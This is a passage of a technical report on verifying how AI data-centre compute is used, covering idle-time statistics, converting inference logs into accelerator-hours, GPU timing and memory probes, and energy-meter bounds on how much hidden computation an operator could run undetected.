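Idle time varies too much between clusters for a standard allowance to work. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) used readings taken every tenth of a second on a research cluster and reports that half of all jobs kept the GPU's processors less than 5% active on average. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a median GPU utilisation of about 52% in Microsoft's production clusters.

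Konishi and colleagues found almost as much variation within one project. Jobs on 17 to 32 servers spent about 1% of their time below 20% utilisation. Jobs on one or two servers, which often prepared data or evaluated models, spent between 69% and 76% of their time below that level. An auditor who applied one average to both groups would badly misjudge how many hours were active. In the example cluster, an error of one percentage point in idle time within reservations changes the active total by 6,000 hours, equivalent to about eight accelerators running all month.

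In the same study, single-server jobs made up 77% of all jobs but took only 1.8% of the allocated time, because most jobs finished within tens of minutes. A long covert campaign run as a single-server job might therefore stand out. If such a job kept its GPUs busy for three weeks, it would be unusual enough to justify asking about it, whatever its label.

Hardware faults are easier to count than the hours lost to them. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures requiring vendor repairs. The Japanese cluster had 21 faults in three months, 13 of them in the first month. Restarting servers fixed ten, but three required replacement parts that took days or weeks to arrive. Konishi and colleagues couldn't calculate reliable repair times because the incident records came from Slack messages with imprecise timestamps.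 A company with similar records could tell an auditor how often machines broke, but would have to guess many of the hours in the "faulty" row.

The scheduler's count of failed jobs doesn't fill this gap. On that cluster, failed jobs accounted for 0.3% of allocated time. Some failed because of programming mistakes, and people cancelled others by hand after a hardware fault. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* cites a survey in which failures took up 56% of the time Meta spent training OPT-175B. An auditor therefore needs dated repair tickets for individual servers.

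### Inference that no customer requested

The 366,000 active hours in the example include much more than the time spent answering customers. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to make many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Evaluation teams run models on large sets of test questions, other teams use models to write synthetic training data, and engineers send prompts while debugging. None of this work needs to go through the service that records customers' requests, so a customer log can legitimately omit all of it.

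Epoch AI has estimated how three developers divide their compute spending. Its figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published before going public. Its figures for Anthropic are based on press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

| Developer and period | Research and development | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
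| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

These shares may already be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, more than the table shows for all of 2025.

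Most research compute doesn't go into the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026) estimate that those runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. They also note that reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, and that research loses more time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting than final training runs do.

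If 60% of compute goes to research and final training runs take between a tenth and a quarter of that, customer traffic and final training together account for only about half of the total. The rest is a mixture of training and inference for research, and these estimates don't show how much is inference. They also measure spending, which is an imperfect guide to accelerator-hours.

In the example cluster, half of the active time is 183,000 accelerator-hours. An auditor who had only the customer log and a list of final training runs would see a residual equivalent to 254 accelerators running all month, even if the company was hiding nothing. If the research teams declared this work but understated it by 5%, about 9,000 accelerator-hours would still be unexplained, enough to run 13 accelerators for the month. A modest covert campaign could therefore easily go unnoticed among ordinary bookkeeping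 mistakes.

The company could reduce this part of the residual by requiring every research job to declare which model it ran, for what purpose and roughly how many tokens it generated. Researchers may resist filling this in for a ten-minute test. But the evidence from Japan suggests small jobs take so little of the total time that the company could be lenient with them and strict about jobs that run for days.

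### Counting hours without the operator's software

An outside verifier can't simply trust the operator's scheduler and telemetry, because someone with sufficient control over a server can reset, forge or suppress its GPU counters (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*). But chip-hours also leave physical traces, which Baker and colleagues suggest measuring with electricity meters on the power distribution unit, the equipment that feeds power to each server. Tamper-evident packaging and video cameras would help reveal interference with the meters. Inspectors might also need to look for hidden cables and backup generators, and could compare the meter readings with the cooling equipment and the heat the building gives off.

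Such inspections can also protect the operator's secrets. Baker and colleagues, borrowing from nuclear practice, suggest that inspectors read the meters' logs on site under supervision, and that the operator open a random sample of the devices to check that they do nothing unauthorised.

Electricity meters are better at showing whether a chip is on than whether it is doing useful work. In one job that Lei and colleagues measured, a GPU drew about 110 watts while its program was loaded but inactive, compared with roughly 35 watts after the program ended. A verifier who counted every hour above the 35-watt level would get 456,000 active hours for the example cluster instead of 366,000. The error would be systematic, so a longer measurement period wouldn't reduce it. A meter that covers a whole server also can't identify which of the eight accelerators used the power.

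Monfared and colleagues tried a different approach that assumes neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy. The verifier sends the GPU a problem, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If another program is using the same parts of the chip, the answer should arrive late. They built four such probes:

- A search puzzle, in which the GPU tries inputs until one produces a sufficiently low output from a scrambling function. Luck affects the solving time, so the verifier needs many samples.
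- A chain of calculations that the GPU has to perform in order. The timing is much more predictable.
- A puzzle based on multiplying large matrices, which uses the same specialised circuits as language models.
- A memory test, in which the verifier places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory and later asks for a calculation that uses it. If something else has pushed the data out, the GPU has to fetch it from the server's slower main memory.

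When the researchers ran language models alongside the first three probes, the answers slowed down, generally more for larger models. The memory test gave the clearest result. On an H100 with a 60-gigabyte block, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in main memory than when it was in the GPU's memory. A model with 72 billion parameters was too big to fit beside the block, so the delay revealed its presence.

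The first three probes have to run continuously, which uses electricity and slows legitimate work. The memory test runs only at random moments and had almost no effect on speed, but its block filled three-quarters of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. That makes it impractical for machines serving large models, but more suitable for machines that the operator says are empty. It would still miss a model small enough to fit in the remaining space.

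Monfared and colleagues spaced the memory tests at random intervals of up to two minutes. At an average of one test a minute, each accelerator would undergo 43,200 tests in a month, enough to estimate to within about half a percentage point the share of time its memory was free. This assumes the test is always right, but the researchers did not set a formal threshold or measure the test's error rate. In the example cluster, accelerators were switched on and supposedly empty for 240,000 hours. If 1% of tests wrongly indicated that the memory was in use, the verifier would count 2,400 hours of activity that never happened, equivalent to more than three accelerators running all month.

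The probes also can't identify an individual chip. Monfared and colleagues describe a way to recognise a GPU's model from small differences in its arithmetic, but a GPU of the same model elsewhere would produce the same result. The verifier would still need to check serial numbers and seal the servers to know that the answers came from the machines on the list.

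## Converting logged tokens into expected accelerator-hours

To convert an inference log into expected accelerator-hours, an auditor needs to know how many tokens an accelerator gets through in an hour. The simplest model has a separate rate for each phase of inference:

*expected hours = uncached input tokens ÷ prefill rate + output tokens ÷ decode rate*

Both rates are in tokens per accelerator-hour. The first term leaves out cached tokens because serving software often keeps a key-value (KV) cache of intermediate results for text the model has already read. When a user asks a follow-up question, the machine can load the results for the earlier conversation and prefill only the new part.

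### One day at DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published enough figures to try the model out. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, an overview of how the company served its V3 and R1 models, covers the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. Users sent 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion were already in the cache, and the models generated 168 billion output tokens. The service used an average of 226.75 nodes (servers with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs each), for a total of 5,442 node-hours, or 43,536 accelerator-hours.

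DeepSeek also gave the average throughput of a node in each phase. Its input rate includes cached tokens, so in this case the auditor has to divide all 608 billion input tokens by it:

| Phase | Tokens | Tokens per second per node | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 608 billion | 73,700 | 2,292 |
| Decode | 168 billion | 14,800 | 3,153 |
| Total | | | 5,445 |

The expected total is within 3 node-hours of the measured one, or about 0.05%. This is suspiciously close, since rounding in the published figures alone could have caused a gap of up to about 24 node-hours. DeepSeek doesn't explain how it calculated the rates, but the obvious way is to divide the day's tokens by the node-hours spent on each phase. If it did that, the two totals would agree whatever the machines were doing. If someone had used 20 of those nodes for a hidden run all day, the average throughput would have been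 lower, and the expected total would still have been about 5,442 node-hours.

A meaningful test needs throughput rates from another source. SGLang's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by a team that develops open-source serving software, reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second for each node of eight H100s, with 2,000-token prompts. At those rates, DeepSeek's 266 billion uncached input tokens and its output tokens would have taken about 3,506 node-hours, or 64% of the node-hours the service used. The remaining 36% would look like undeclared work equivalent to 645 GPUs running all day.

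The 36% has several possible innocent explanations. The H800 is an H100 with slower links between chips, and DeepSeek's contexts were longer, averaging 4,989 tokens for each output token. A public service also can't keep its machines as evenly loaded as a benchmark can. But an auditor with only the log and the benchmark couldn't tell how much of the 36% these differences explained.

Small gaps in the log matter even when the rates are right. According to DeepSeek's figures, a node prefilled about 32,200 uncached tokens per second, if cached tokens took no compute. If the log didn't record cache hits and the auditor assumed a 50% share instead of the actual 56%, the estimate of uncached input would rise from 266 billion to 304 billion tokens. That would add 327 node-hours to the compute that the log appears to explain, which is 6% of the day's total, or 109 GPUs running for 24 hours. A hidden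 run of that size would leave no residual. An equal error in the other direction would make an honest company seem to be hiding 109 GPUs.

### Counting operations

Baker and colleagues propose a conversion that starts from arithmetic instead of tokens, which they call Option A:

*accelerator-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)*

A language model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter (weight) it uses, plus some more for attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. Suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters per token and its log lists a trillion uncached tokens. Ignoring attention, processing those tokens takes about 8 × 10²² operations. A chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 22,000 hours at full utilisation, 56,000 hours at 40% and 111,000 hours at 20%.

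The verifier therefore has to assume a utilisation, and assuming too low a figure can let hidden use go undetected. If it assumes 20% and the operator can reach 40%, the operator can finish the declared work in half the expected time and spend the other 56,000 hours on something else, while its logged tokens still appear to account for all the hours. To prevent this, the verifier assumes that the operator is very efficient. But if it assumes 40%, an honest operator that runs at 20% can account for only half its hours, and the verifier can't distinguish it from one that runs at 40% and hides the rest.

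Baker and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well the software fits them. They suggest that the verifier assume the best utilisation achievable in practice rather than a large overestimate. The verifier could also help the operator reach that level, possibly with compensation, although this would mean transferring technology to a rival. They also note that an operator may have a legitimate reason to be inefficient, such as running a service that has to answer quickly.

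*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) applies the same relationship in reverse. For each customer, a cloud company would multiply the number of chips by their peak rate, utilisation and active time to get total operations, then check its records against billed accelerator-hours. If it can't measure the operations, it can estimate them from the billed hours and a default utilisation. But checking that estimate against the billed hours is as circular as the DeepSeek calculation.

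### Why tokens per accelerator-hour vary

A single pass through a model takes at least as long as the chip needs to read the weights from memory. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters on Nvidia's older A100. In a 16-bit format, the weights take up 14 GB. The memory supplies about 2,000 GB per second, so each pass takes at least 7 milliseconds. One user can therefore receive at most about 145 tokens per second, although the chip's arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000.

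Batching closes much of this gap, because one read of the weights can serve many requests. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) models the time per pass as a fixed overhead plus additional time for each token above a threshold. Below the threshold, a pass that generates one token for each of 64 users takes about as long as a pass that generates one token for a single user. Lian and colleagues cite effective utilisation of 5–10% for a single request and 80–90% for a well-chosen batch. Quiet periods therefore use more accelerator-hours per token if the operator leaves all its machines on. DeepSeek runs inference on fewer nodes at night and uses the spare ones for research and training.

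Longer contexts take more time in both prefill and decode. During decode, the chip must read the KV cache for all earlier tokens to generate each new one. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (Pandey, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of each decode step that goes to attention on an H100. As prompts grew from 1,024 tokens to the longest in the analysis, that share rose from 66% to 90% for a model with 8 billion parameters, but only from 7% to 17% for one with 405 billion, because the larger model takes much longer to read its weights.

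The cache also takes up memory, which limits the batch size. If a chip has 64 GB free after loading the model and each token of context needs 64 KB, the chip can hold a million tokens. That is enough for 500 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, but only 31 conversations of 32,000 tokens each.

In prefill, part of the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. A million input tokens could be 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens or ten prompts of 100,000. The second set needs about 100 times as much attention work, even though the log's total is the same. Pandey and colleagues therefore calculate the cost of each request:

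*GPU-seconds = P + output tokens × D*

P is the compute needed to prefill the whole prompt, and D is the compute needed to generate each output token, which rises with the average context length. An auditor can total the compute over all requests if the log records the length of each one.

Caching matters most for agents, which resend a long and growing history at every step. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describe a new test, based on recorded sessions of coding agents, in InferenceX, a public benchmark that tracks inference speed on many chips. The median input is 140,000 tokens, and the median share that a perfect cache could supply is 99.2%. That leaves only 1,120 tokens to prefill, and the number would double if the share fell to 98.4%. Because such a small error matters so much, an estimate of the cached share is of little use for this kind of traffic, and the log needs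 an actual count of cached tokens.

With speculative decoding, the number of output tokens no longer matches the number of passes through the main model. A faster method drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass and accepts some or all of them. If it accepts an average of 1.5 draft tokens, each pass yields an average of 2.5 tokens instead of one. Checking takes some extra arithmetic, but at small batch sizes the chip has ample spare capacity for it. The acceptance rate depends on how predictable the text is, so two months with the same number of output tokens could need quite different numbers of accelerator-hours.

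Number format and model size both affect how much data the chip has to read. SemiAnalysis calculates that the model GLM-5 needs 42 GB of weights per token in 8-bit format and 21 GB in 4-bit. In SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, Nvidia's GB300 system had up to 65 times the throughput of H100s when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 switched to 4-bit.

The accelerator-hours needed per token depend more on how many parameters a model uses for each token than on how many it has in total. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of its network, while Llama 3.1 405B uses every parameter for every token. In results NVIDIA reports from the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 generated 31 times as many tokens per second as Llama 3.1 405B on the same kind of chip, although it is the larger model.

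Latency targets can matter just as much. An operator that promises fast answers has to use small batches, which waste much of the chip's capacity. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second reduced each GPU's throughput from 5,900 to 200. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* cites a more gradual decline for the model Kimi K3 on coding-agent traffic, where going from 50 to 200 tokens per second per user reduced throughput by about two-thirds.

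A target for how soon the first token appears separately reduces throughput, because the server has to split long prompts into chunks and generate other users' tokens in between. Lian and colleagues found that, compared with no chunking, the smallest chunks reduced throughput by 15% with 8,000-token contexts and by 60% with 64,000-token contexts. With a more typical chunk size and 64,000-token contexts, the loss was 20% for agents that sent requests continuously and 2% for traffic that resembled human users.

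The benchmarks give some idea of how large these effects are:

| What changes | Tokens per second per accelerator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| User speed from about 25 to 260 tokens/s (SemiAnalysis) | 5,900 to 200 | 30 |
| User speed from 54 to 100 tokens/s, DeepSeek-R1 on H100 (SemiAnalysis) | 554 to 149 | 3.7 |
| User speed from 54 to 100 tokens/s, DeepSeek-R1 on GB200 (SemiAnalysis) | 6,310 to 4,728 | 1.3 |
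| User speed from 50 to 200 tokens/s, Kimi K3 on B300 (Morph) | 6,083 to 2,027 | 3.0 |
| H100 to GB200, DeepSeek-R1 at 100 tokens/s per user (SemiAnalysis) | 149 to 4,728 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 405B to DeepSeek-R1 on GB300 (NVIDIA) | 259 to 8,064 | 31 |
| Six months of software updates, DeepSeek-R1 on GB300 (NVIDIA) | 2,907 to 8,064 | 2.8 |

These ratios overlap, so multiplying them would be wrong. Some benchmarks also count input and output tokens together, so an auditor can't use their rates in the decode term. Still, a token count alone could easily correspond to thirty times as many accelerator-hours in one setting as in another.

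### What the log should record

Much of this uncertainty disappears once the auditor knows which model ran, on which chips and with what settings. Common serving software already produces many of the necessary figures. Boettiger Lab, a research group with a small cluster in Berkeley, runs a dashboard that estimates the carbon footprint of its language models from existing telemetry. For each model and node, the software reports input and output tokens, cache hits, the number of requests in progress and the share of draft tokens accepted.

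An auditor would want to keep at least the following:

| Log field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and number format | The auditor applies the rates of one model to another |
| Cached and uncached input tokens | A guess at the cached share shifts the balance by several per cent or more |
| Length of each prompt and answer | Totals conceal the extra cost of long contexts |
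| Batch size over time | Half-empty batches look like hidden use |
| Draft tokens proposed and accepted | The auditor can't work out how many passes the output took |
| Hardware pool and number of accelerators | Hours on old and new chips get the same rate |
| Software version and latency settings | An upgrade or a faster service tier looks like a change in hidden use |

Output counts also need to include reasoning tokens, which a model generates before its answer. These take machine time like other output tokens, even if the user never sees them.

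The Berkeley dashboard shows how such records can mislead. It identifies a model by its name and node, so if the lab reuses a name for different weights, the records merge. One of its models runs across two nodes, but only the first reports tokens. An auditor who doesn't know this would see activity on the second node with no logged tokens to explain it. The dashboard's history also covers only 15 days, which is too short for a monthly balance.

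Some fields rarely change and need recording only once for each pool of machines. The log must include cached tokens and lengths for every request, which adds a few numbers to each existing entry. Customers also have a reason to want these records, because they pay by the token. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes a billing system that ties the model deployment, cache use, token count and charge to the same call, backed by cryptographic proofs or secure hardware. An auditor could reuse most of that system for a compute balance, although whether the entries are true is a separate question.

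### Calibrating on known traffic

Even with a detailed log, the auditor needs to know how fast the hardware processes tokens. Calculating these rates from a chip's specifications gives poor estimates. The usual method is a roofline model, which assumes that the chip's peak arithmetic rate or its memory speed is the only limit. Pandey and colleagues compared such a model with measurements on H100s and found average errors of 57% for prefill and 40% for decode. Because a roofline leaves out overheads, it tends to overestimate the machine's speed, so an honest operator's log would again appear to account for too few accelerator-hours. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) also uses a roofline to convert tokens into serving time, but bases its assumed efficiency on measurements, such as 34–48% utilisation for attention during prefill.

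Pandey and colleagues' own model includes many of the overheads and reduced the average error to about 9% on H100s. On the newer GB300, the average error was 17% for decode and 20% for prefill. Errors can be larger for a complete deployment. When Pandey and colleagues predicted the throughput of an eight-GPU server, the median error ranged from 4% to 27%, depending on the language model and the lengths of prompts and answers.

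Some of this error is easy to remove. For one model, the predicted prefill time was off by 6.3% to 8.0%, in the same direction, at every prompt length from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. A single test on known traffic would reveal this bias, and correcting for it would leave an error of less than 1%. Nuclear plants correct their scales in the same way, by measuring a standard.

Simulators fitted to measurements can be even more accurate. *LLMServingSim 2.0* (2026) reports an average error of 2.4% across several performance measures, and *LLM-Emu* (2026) predicts throughput to within 1.9%. The *LLM-Emu* result comes from single servers whose test traffic matched the traffic used for the measurements, and measuring each new combination of model, hardware and settings takes several hours of GPU time. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) notes that some other tools also need new measurements whenever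 the model, the chip or the number of chips sharing a model changes.

*KernelSight-LM* (2026) shows why the average error can be misleading. Its simulator has a median throughput error of 3%, with less than 1% under light load and up to 8% when the machine is saturated. Under light load, the server produces tokens as fast as requests arrive, so throughput is easy to predict but gives an auditor little idea of how many hours the work needed. The 8% figure is therefore more relevant. The same study found a median error of 436% for another simulator, Vidur, because its measurements came from a different operating mode than the one the servers used.

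Suppose the example cluster spent 100,000 of its 366,000 active hours on logged inference. A 2% conversion error would equal 2,000 accelerator-hours, or about three accelerators running all month. An 8% error would equal 11 accelerators, and a 40% error would equal 56.

An auditor can also calibrate on the service's own traffic, without a simulator. Suppose a pool of machines uses 29,000 accelerator-hours in one day to handle 200 billion uncached input tokens and 100 billion output tokens. The next day it uses 29,500 accelerator-hours to handle 100 billion uncached input tokens and 150 billion output tokens. Solving the two equations gives 70 accelerator-hours per billion uncached input tokens and 150 per billion output tokens. With more days, the auditor can also see how far each day's accelerator-hours depart from the total the fitted rates predict, which is a start towards estimating σ.

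If a covert campaign is already using a few per cent of the pool on every calibration day, the fitted rates will include its hours, and those hours will look like normal inference in later balances. Someone who knew about the calibration could also slow the machines down for it, then run them at full speed later and use the spare hours for hidden work. It is safer to replay a sample of logged requests on machines that the verifier watches, at the batch sizes and latency settings in the log, and compare the result with the rates fitted to the live service. A large difference would need an explanation before anyone used either set of rates.

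Rates also go out of date. NVIDIA reports that software improvements raised DeepSeek-R1's throughput on GB300 chips by a factor of 2.77 in six months. If an operator made the same improvement and the auditor kept using the old rates, the logged tokens would appear to account for all the pool's hours but would actually take only 36% of them. The operator could use the other 64% for anything else, and the residual would still be zero. The auditor therefore has to recalibrate after every significant software update, and needs a way to learn of updates the operator doesn't mention.

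## What energy meters can and cannot rule out

An auditor who converts tokens into accelerator-hours depends on the operator for many details, such as software versions and batch sizes. Energy is an attractive second measure because it depends much less on the operator. A meter on the supply cable can record the electricity used by every operation, including those for the engineer's unlogged prompts, without relying on the operator's scheduler, its drivers or the chip's own counters. But the meter measures joules, and the auditor needs to know how much computing those joules powered.

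### From joules to operations

Baker and colleagues call this conversion Option B. Option A counted active accelerator-hours and assumed a utilisation. Option B estimates the number of operations from the power draw:

*operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt*

P(t) is the power in watts at time t, e(t) is the chip's efficiency in operations per joule, and the integral adds up their product over the period. A chip that draws a steady 400 watts for an hour, at 500 billion operations per joule, performs 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

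The verifier compares this total with the operations in the declared work. For training, it has to allow for operations that a chip repeats because that is quicker than fetching a stored result. Inference doesn't repeat operations this way by default, so the comparison is simpler. Option B also eases the main problem with Option A, which is that an honest but slow operator can look as if it is hiding half its work. A chip that spends most of an hour waiting for data usually draws less power than one that computes throughout, so the energy reading helps distinguish slow work from hidden work.

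The hard part is knowing e(t). Baker and colleagues list many things that affect it, including clock speed, temperature, cooling and wear. They mention that Meta's throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day when it trained Llama 3. The type of work also affects efficiency, so a reading may only narrow the possibilities to a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was running one. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of them.

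Even then, an operator could hide some work. Suppose the reading on one server fits either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and the reading on another fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could report 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second when they really performed 200 of B and 200 of A. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only combinations that use the servers about as efficiently as possible.

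### Why one energy total fits many workloads

Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden computing such a menu could contain. They start from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

*P = rF + P₀*

F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy each one uses. P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip would draw without computing anything. Operations use so little energy that the natural unit for r is the picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule.

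The meter measures only total power, P. Even if the verifier knew that 300 watts of P went to computing, it could not tell from the reading whether the chip was performing 150 trillion operations per second at 2 pJ each or 300 trillion at 1 pJ each.

The energy per operation varies because transistors use energy mainly when they switch, and different work switches different numbers of them. Kimpson and colleagues measured the effects on an Nvidia A100 multiplying large matrices:

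- The number format made the largest difference, a factor of 13.5. Arithmetic on 32-bit numbers engages far more circuitry than arithmetic on 8-bit integers.
- The values of the numbers made a difference of 1.88 times, because some sequences of numbers flip more bits than others.
- Where the chip kept the data changed the energy by only 4%. The effect would probably be larger for work that moves more data per operation.

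Supply voltage matters too, since energy per operation grows with its square and chips need more voltage at higher clock speeds. The researchers weren't allowed to control the clock speed, so they took a factor of about 1.5 for this effect from general knowledge of such chips. Even without that factor, measured energy ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation, a factor of about 25.

### The hidden-compute bound

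To derive a bound despite this ambiguity, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is perfect and tamper-proof, and that the declared work really ran. A meter can't confirm that the work ran, so the verifier would have to check this by other means, such as re-execution. If some of the declared work never ran, its energy and machine time would be available for something else, and the bound would not hold.

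The chip's energy use over the whole period then has three parts:

*energy = r(declared) × declared operations + r(covert) × covert operations + overhead*

An honest operator might have had a high energy cost per operation and a high overhead, so the verifier can't treat a total as suspicious unless it exceeds what that operator would have used. If the true costs were low, some energy is left over before the total reaches that level. The leftover energy could pay for this much covert work:

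*covert operations = [(r(high) − r(low)) × declared operations + range of overhead energy] ÷ r(covert)*

Here r(high) and r(low) are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r(covert) is the lowest plausible energy per covert one. Kimpson and colleagues divide the result by the chip's capacity, meaning the number of operations it could perform in the period at its peak rate in the declared number format. This gives the energy allowance:

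*energy allowance = [h × (r(high) − r(low)) + ΔP₀ ÷ F(max)] ÷ r(covert)*

The declared utilisation, h, is the declared work as a share of that capacity. ΔP₀ is the gap in watts between the highest and lowest plausible overhead, and F(max) is the chip's peak rate in the declared format.

Covert work also needs machine time. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. The last symbol, γ, is the peak rate of the covert work's number format divided by that of the declared format. An A100 has a published peak of 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, so γ is 2 if the declared work uses the former and the covert work the latter. The hidden-compute bound is whichever limit is lower:

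*β(h) = min[energy allowance, (1 − h)γ]*

More declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work should have used, but leaves less time for anything else. The operator chooses h, so a verifier can rely only on the largest β across all values of h.

### Measurements on an A100

For declared work in a 16-bit format, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. The overhead had a range of 41.2 watts, and the cheapest covert operation cost 0.51 pJ. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

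| Declared utilisation (h) | Energy allowance | Machine-time limit, (1 − h)γ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case is β = 1.16, when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The declared work averages 131 trillion operations per second, which could take anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. That gap of 143 watts, plus another 41 from the overhead range, gives 184 watts. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that would be enough for about 361 trillion covert operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak.

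The result can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run at twice the rate of 16-bit operations. A result above 1 means the meter can't rule out more hidden work than the chip could do by running 16-bit arithmetic for the whole period.

An operator can't easily rule out hidden use by keeping h near 1. Inference often has low utilisation, particularly in decode, and the formula counts declared work as if the chip had done it at full speed. A chip that works for an hour at 30% utilisation therefore counts as having 42 minutes free, even if memory traffic kept it busy throughout.

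The three inputs came from separate experiments on one chip. To find how much energy declared work uses, the researchers tried 60 combinations of number format, number values and data location, and kept the range for the 16-bit format. Using this range assumes the verifier can confirm which format the declared work used.

The overhead estimate comes from 25 readings of the chip in different idle states. The lowest was 62.9 watts, before any program had started, and the highest was 96.2 watts, just after heavy computation. Allowing for a 5% meter error in each direction widened the range to 59.8–101.0 watts.

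The energy estimate for covert work comes from adding varying amounts of extra arithmetic to a fixed ten-second schedule and measuring how much the total energy rose per added operation. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a figure about 0.26 pJ higher for 8-bit work, because the total includes baseline energy that the chip would have used anyway. That would have overstated the energy hidden work uses and understated β.

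The bound deliberately favours the operator. It assumes the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive declared and covert work, and an operator may not be able to achieve all three at once. It also uses the published peak rates. With the rates the researchers achieved, β falls to 0.91. In a demonstration on another A100, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without exceeding the alarm level. The true worst case for that kind of chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is far too large for a verifier who wants to rule out a covert campaign.

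### What further checks add

Kimpson and colleagues then calculate how far the bound would fall if the verifier knew more. Each row below keeps the checks and assumptions of the rows above it:

| What the verifier adds | β | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the declared number format | 1.16 | The declared work really ran in that format |
| Re-execution of declared work | 0.34 | The verifier knows the original clock speed, and its own hardware uses nearly the same energy |
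| Limit on the type of covert work | 0.071 | Covert work costs at least as much per operation as the transformer blocks in the experiment |
| Narrower overhead range | 0.059 | The chip had a program and data loaded throughout |

Re-execution lets the verifier measure the energy that the declared work needs, instead of allowing for anything from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. Some uncertainty remains because no two chips are identical. Three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%, and the researchers assumed a remaining gap of 0.05 pJ per operation. If the gap were 0.2 pJ, their example for hardware from different vendors, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

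The clock condition is much harder to meet. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed the operator used, it doesn't know the voltage either, and its own measurement could be off by a factor of about 1.5. Re-execution would then leave β at about 1, hardly better than checking the number format alone. The verifier might learn the clock speed from authenticated chip telemetry, a rule that fixes the clock, or an antenna that picks up the chip's electromagnetic emissions, but according to Kimpson and colleagues, none of these is ready to deploy. All the lower figures in the table depend on solving this problem, so a verifier with today's tools should plan on a β of about 1.

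The fall to 0.071 depends on assuming that the covert work is useful computation. The 0.51 pJ figure is for multiplying zeros, which uses little energy but produces nothing useful. The researchers therefore converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. Two versions of this layer used about 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation. Using 2.53 pJ, the lower confidence limit for the version that used less energy, cuts the number of hidden operations that each spare joule could power by a factor of five. But they measured only these two versions, and don't claim that every useful computation uses at least as much energy.

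The last row excludes idle readings taken before a program had loaded, because a chip that is working throughout the period can't be in that state. This narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the bound. A trusted sensor that measured overhead directly could bring β down to 0.030.

All these figures come from the on-chip energy counter of one GPU model rather than from an external meter. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, so the researchers used the 5% tolerance from documentation for much older chips. They give no bound for a whole facility. With many chips, the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among them, and it is an open question how much this would widen the range of possible explanations.

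### Why watching for longer doesn't settle it

A longer observation period averages out random noise in the meter, as repeated measurements do at a nuclear plant. But it doesn't shrink the worst-case allowance of 184 watts, which behaves like a systematic error because it comes from not knowing how much energy the operations use.

The length of the period cancels out in the formula for β. If the verifier watches for twice as long, the spare energy and the chip's capacity both double. The hidden share therefore stays the same, but the amount of hidden work that the meter can't rule out doubles.

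Kimpson and colleagues use only the total energy. Measuring how power draw changes over time would help more because it provides additional information. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses current sensors on a newer Nvidia chip, the H200, to study what such measurements show about the type of work.

### Energy per token

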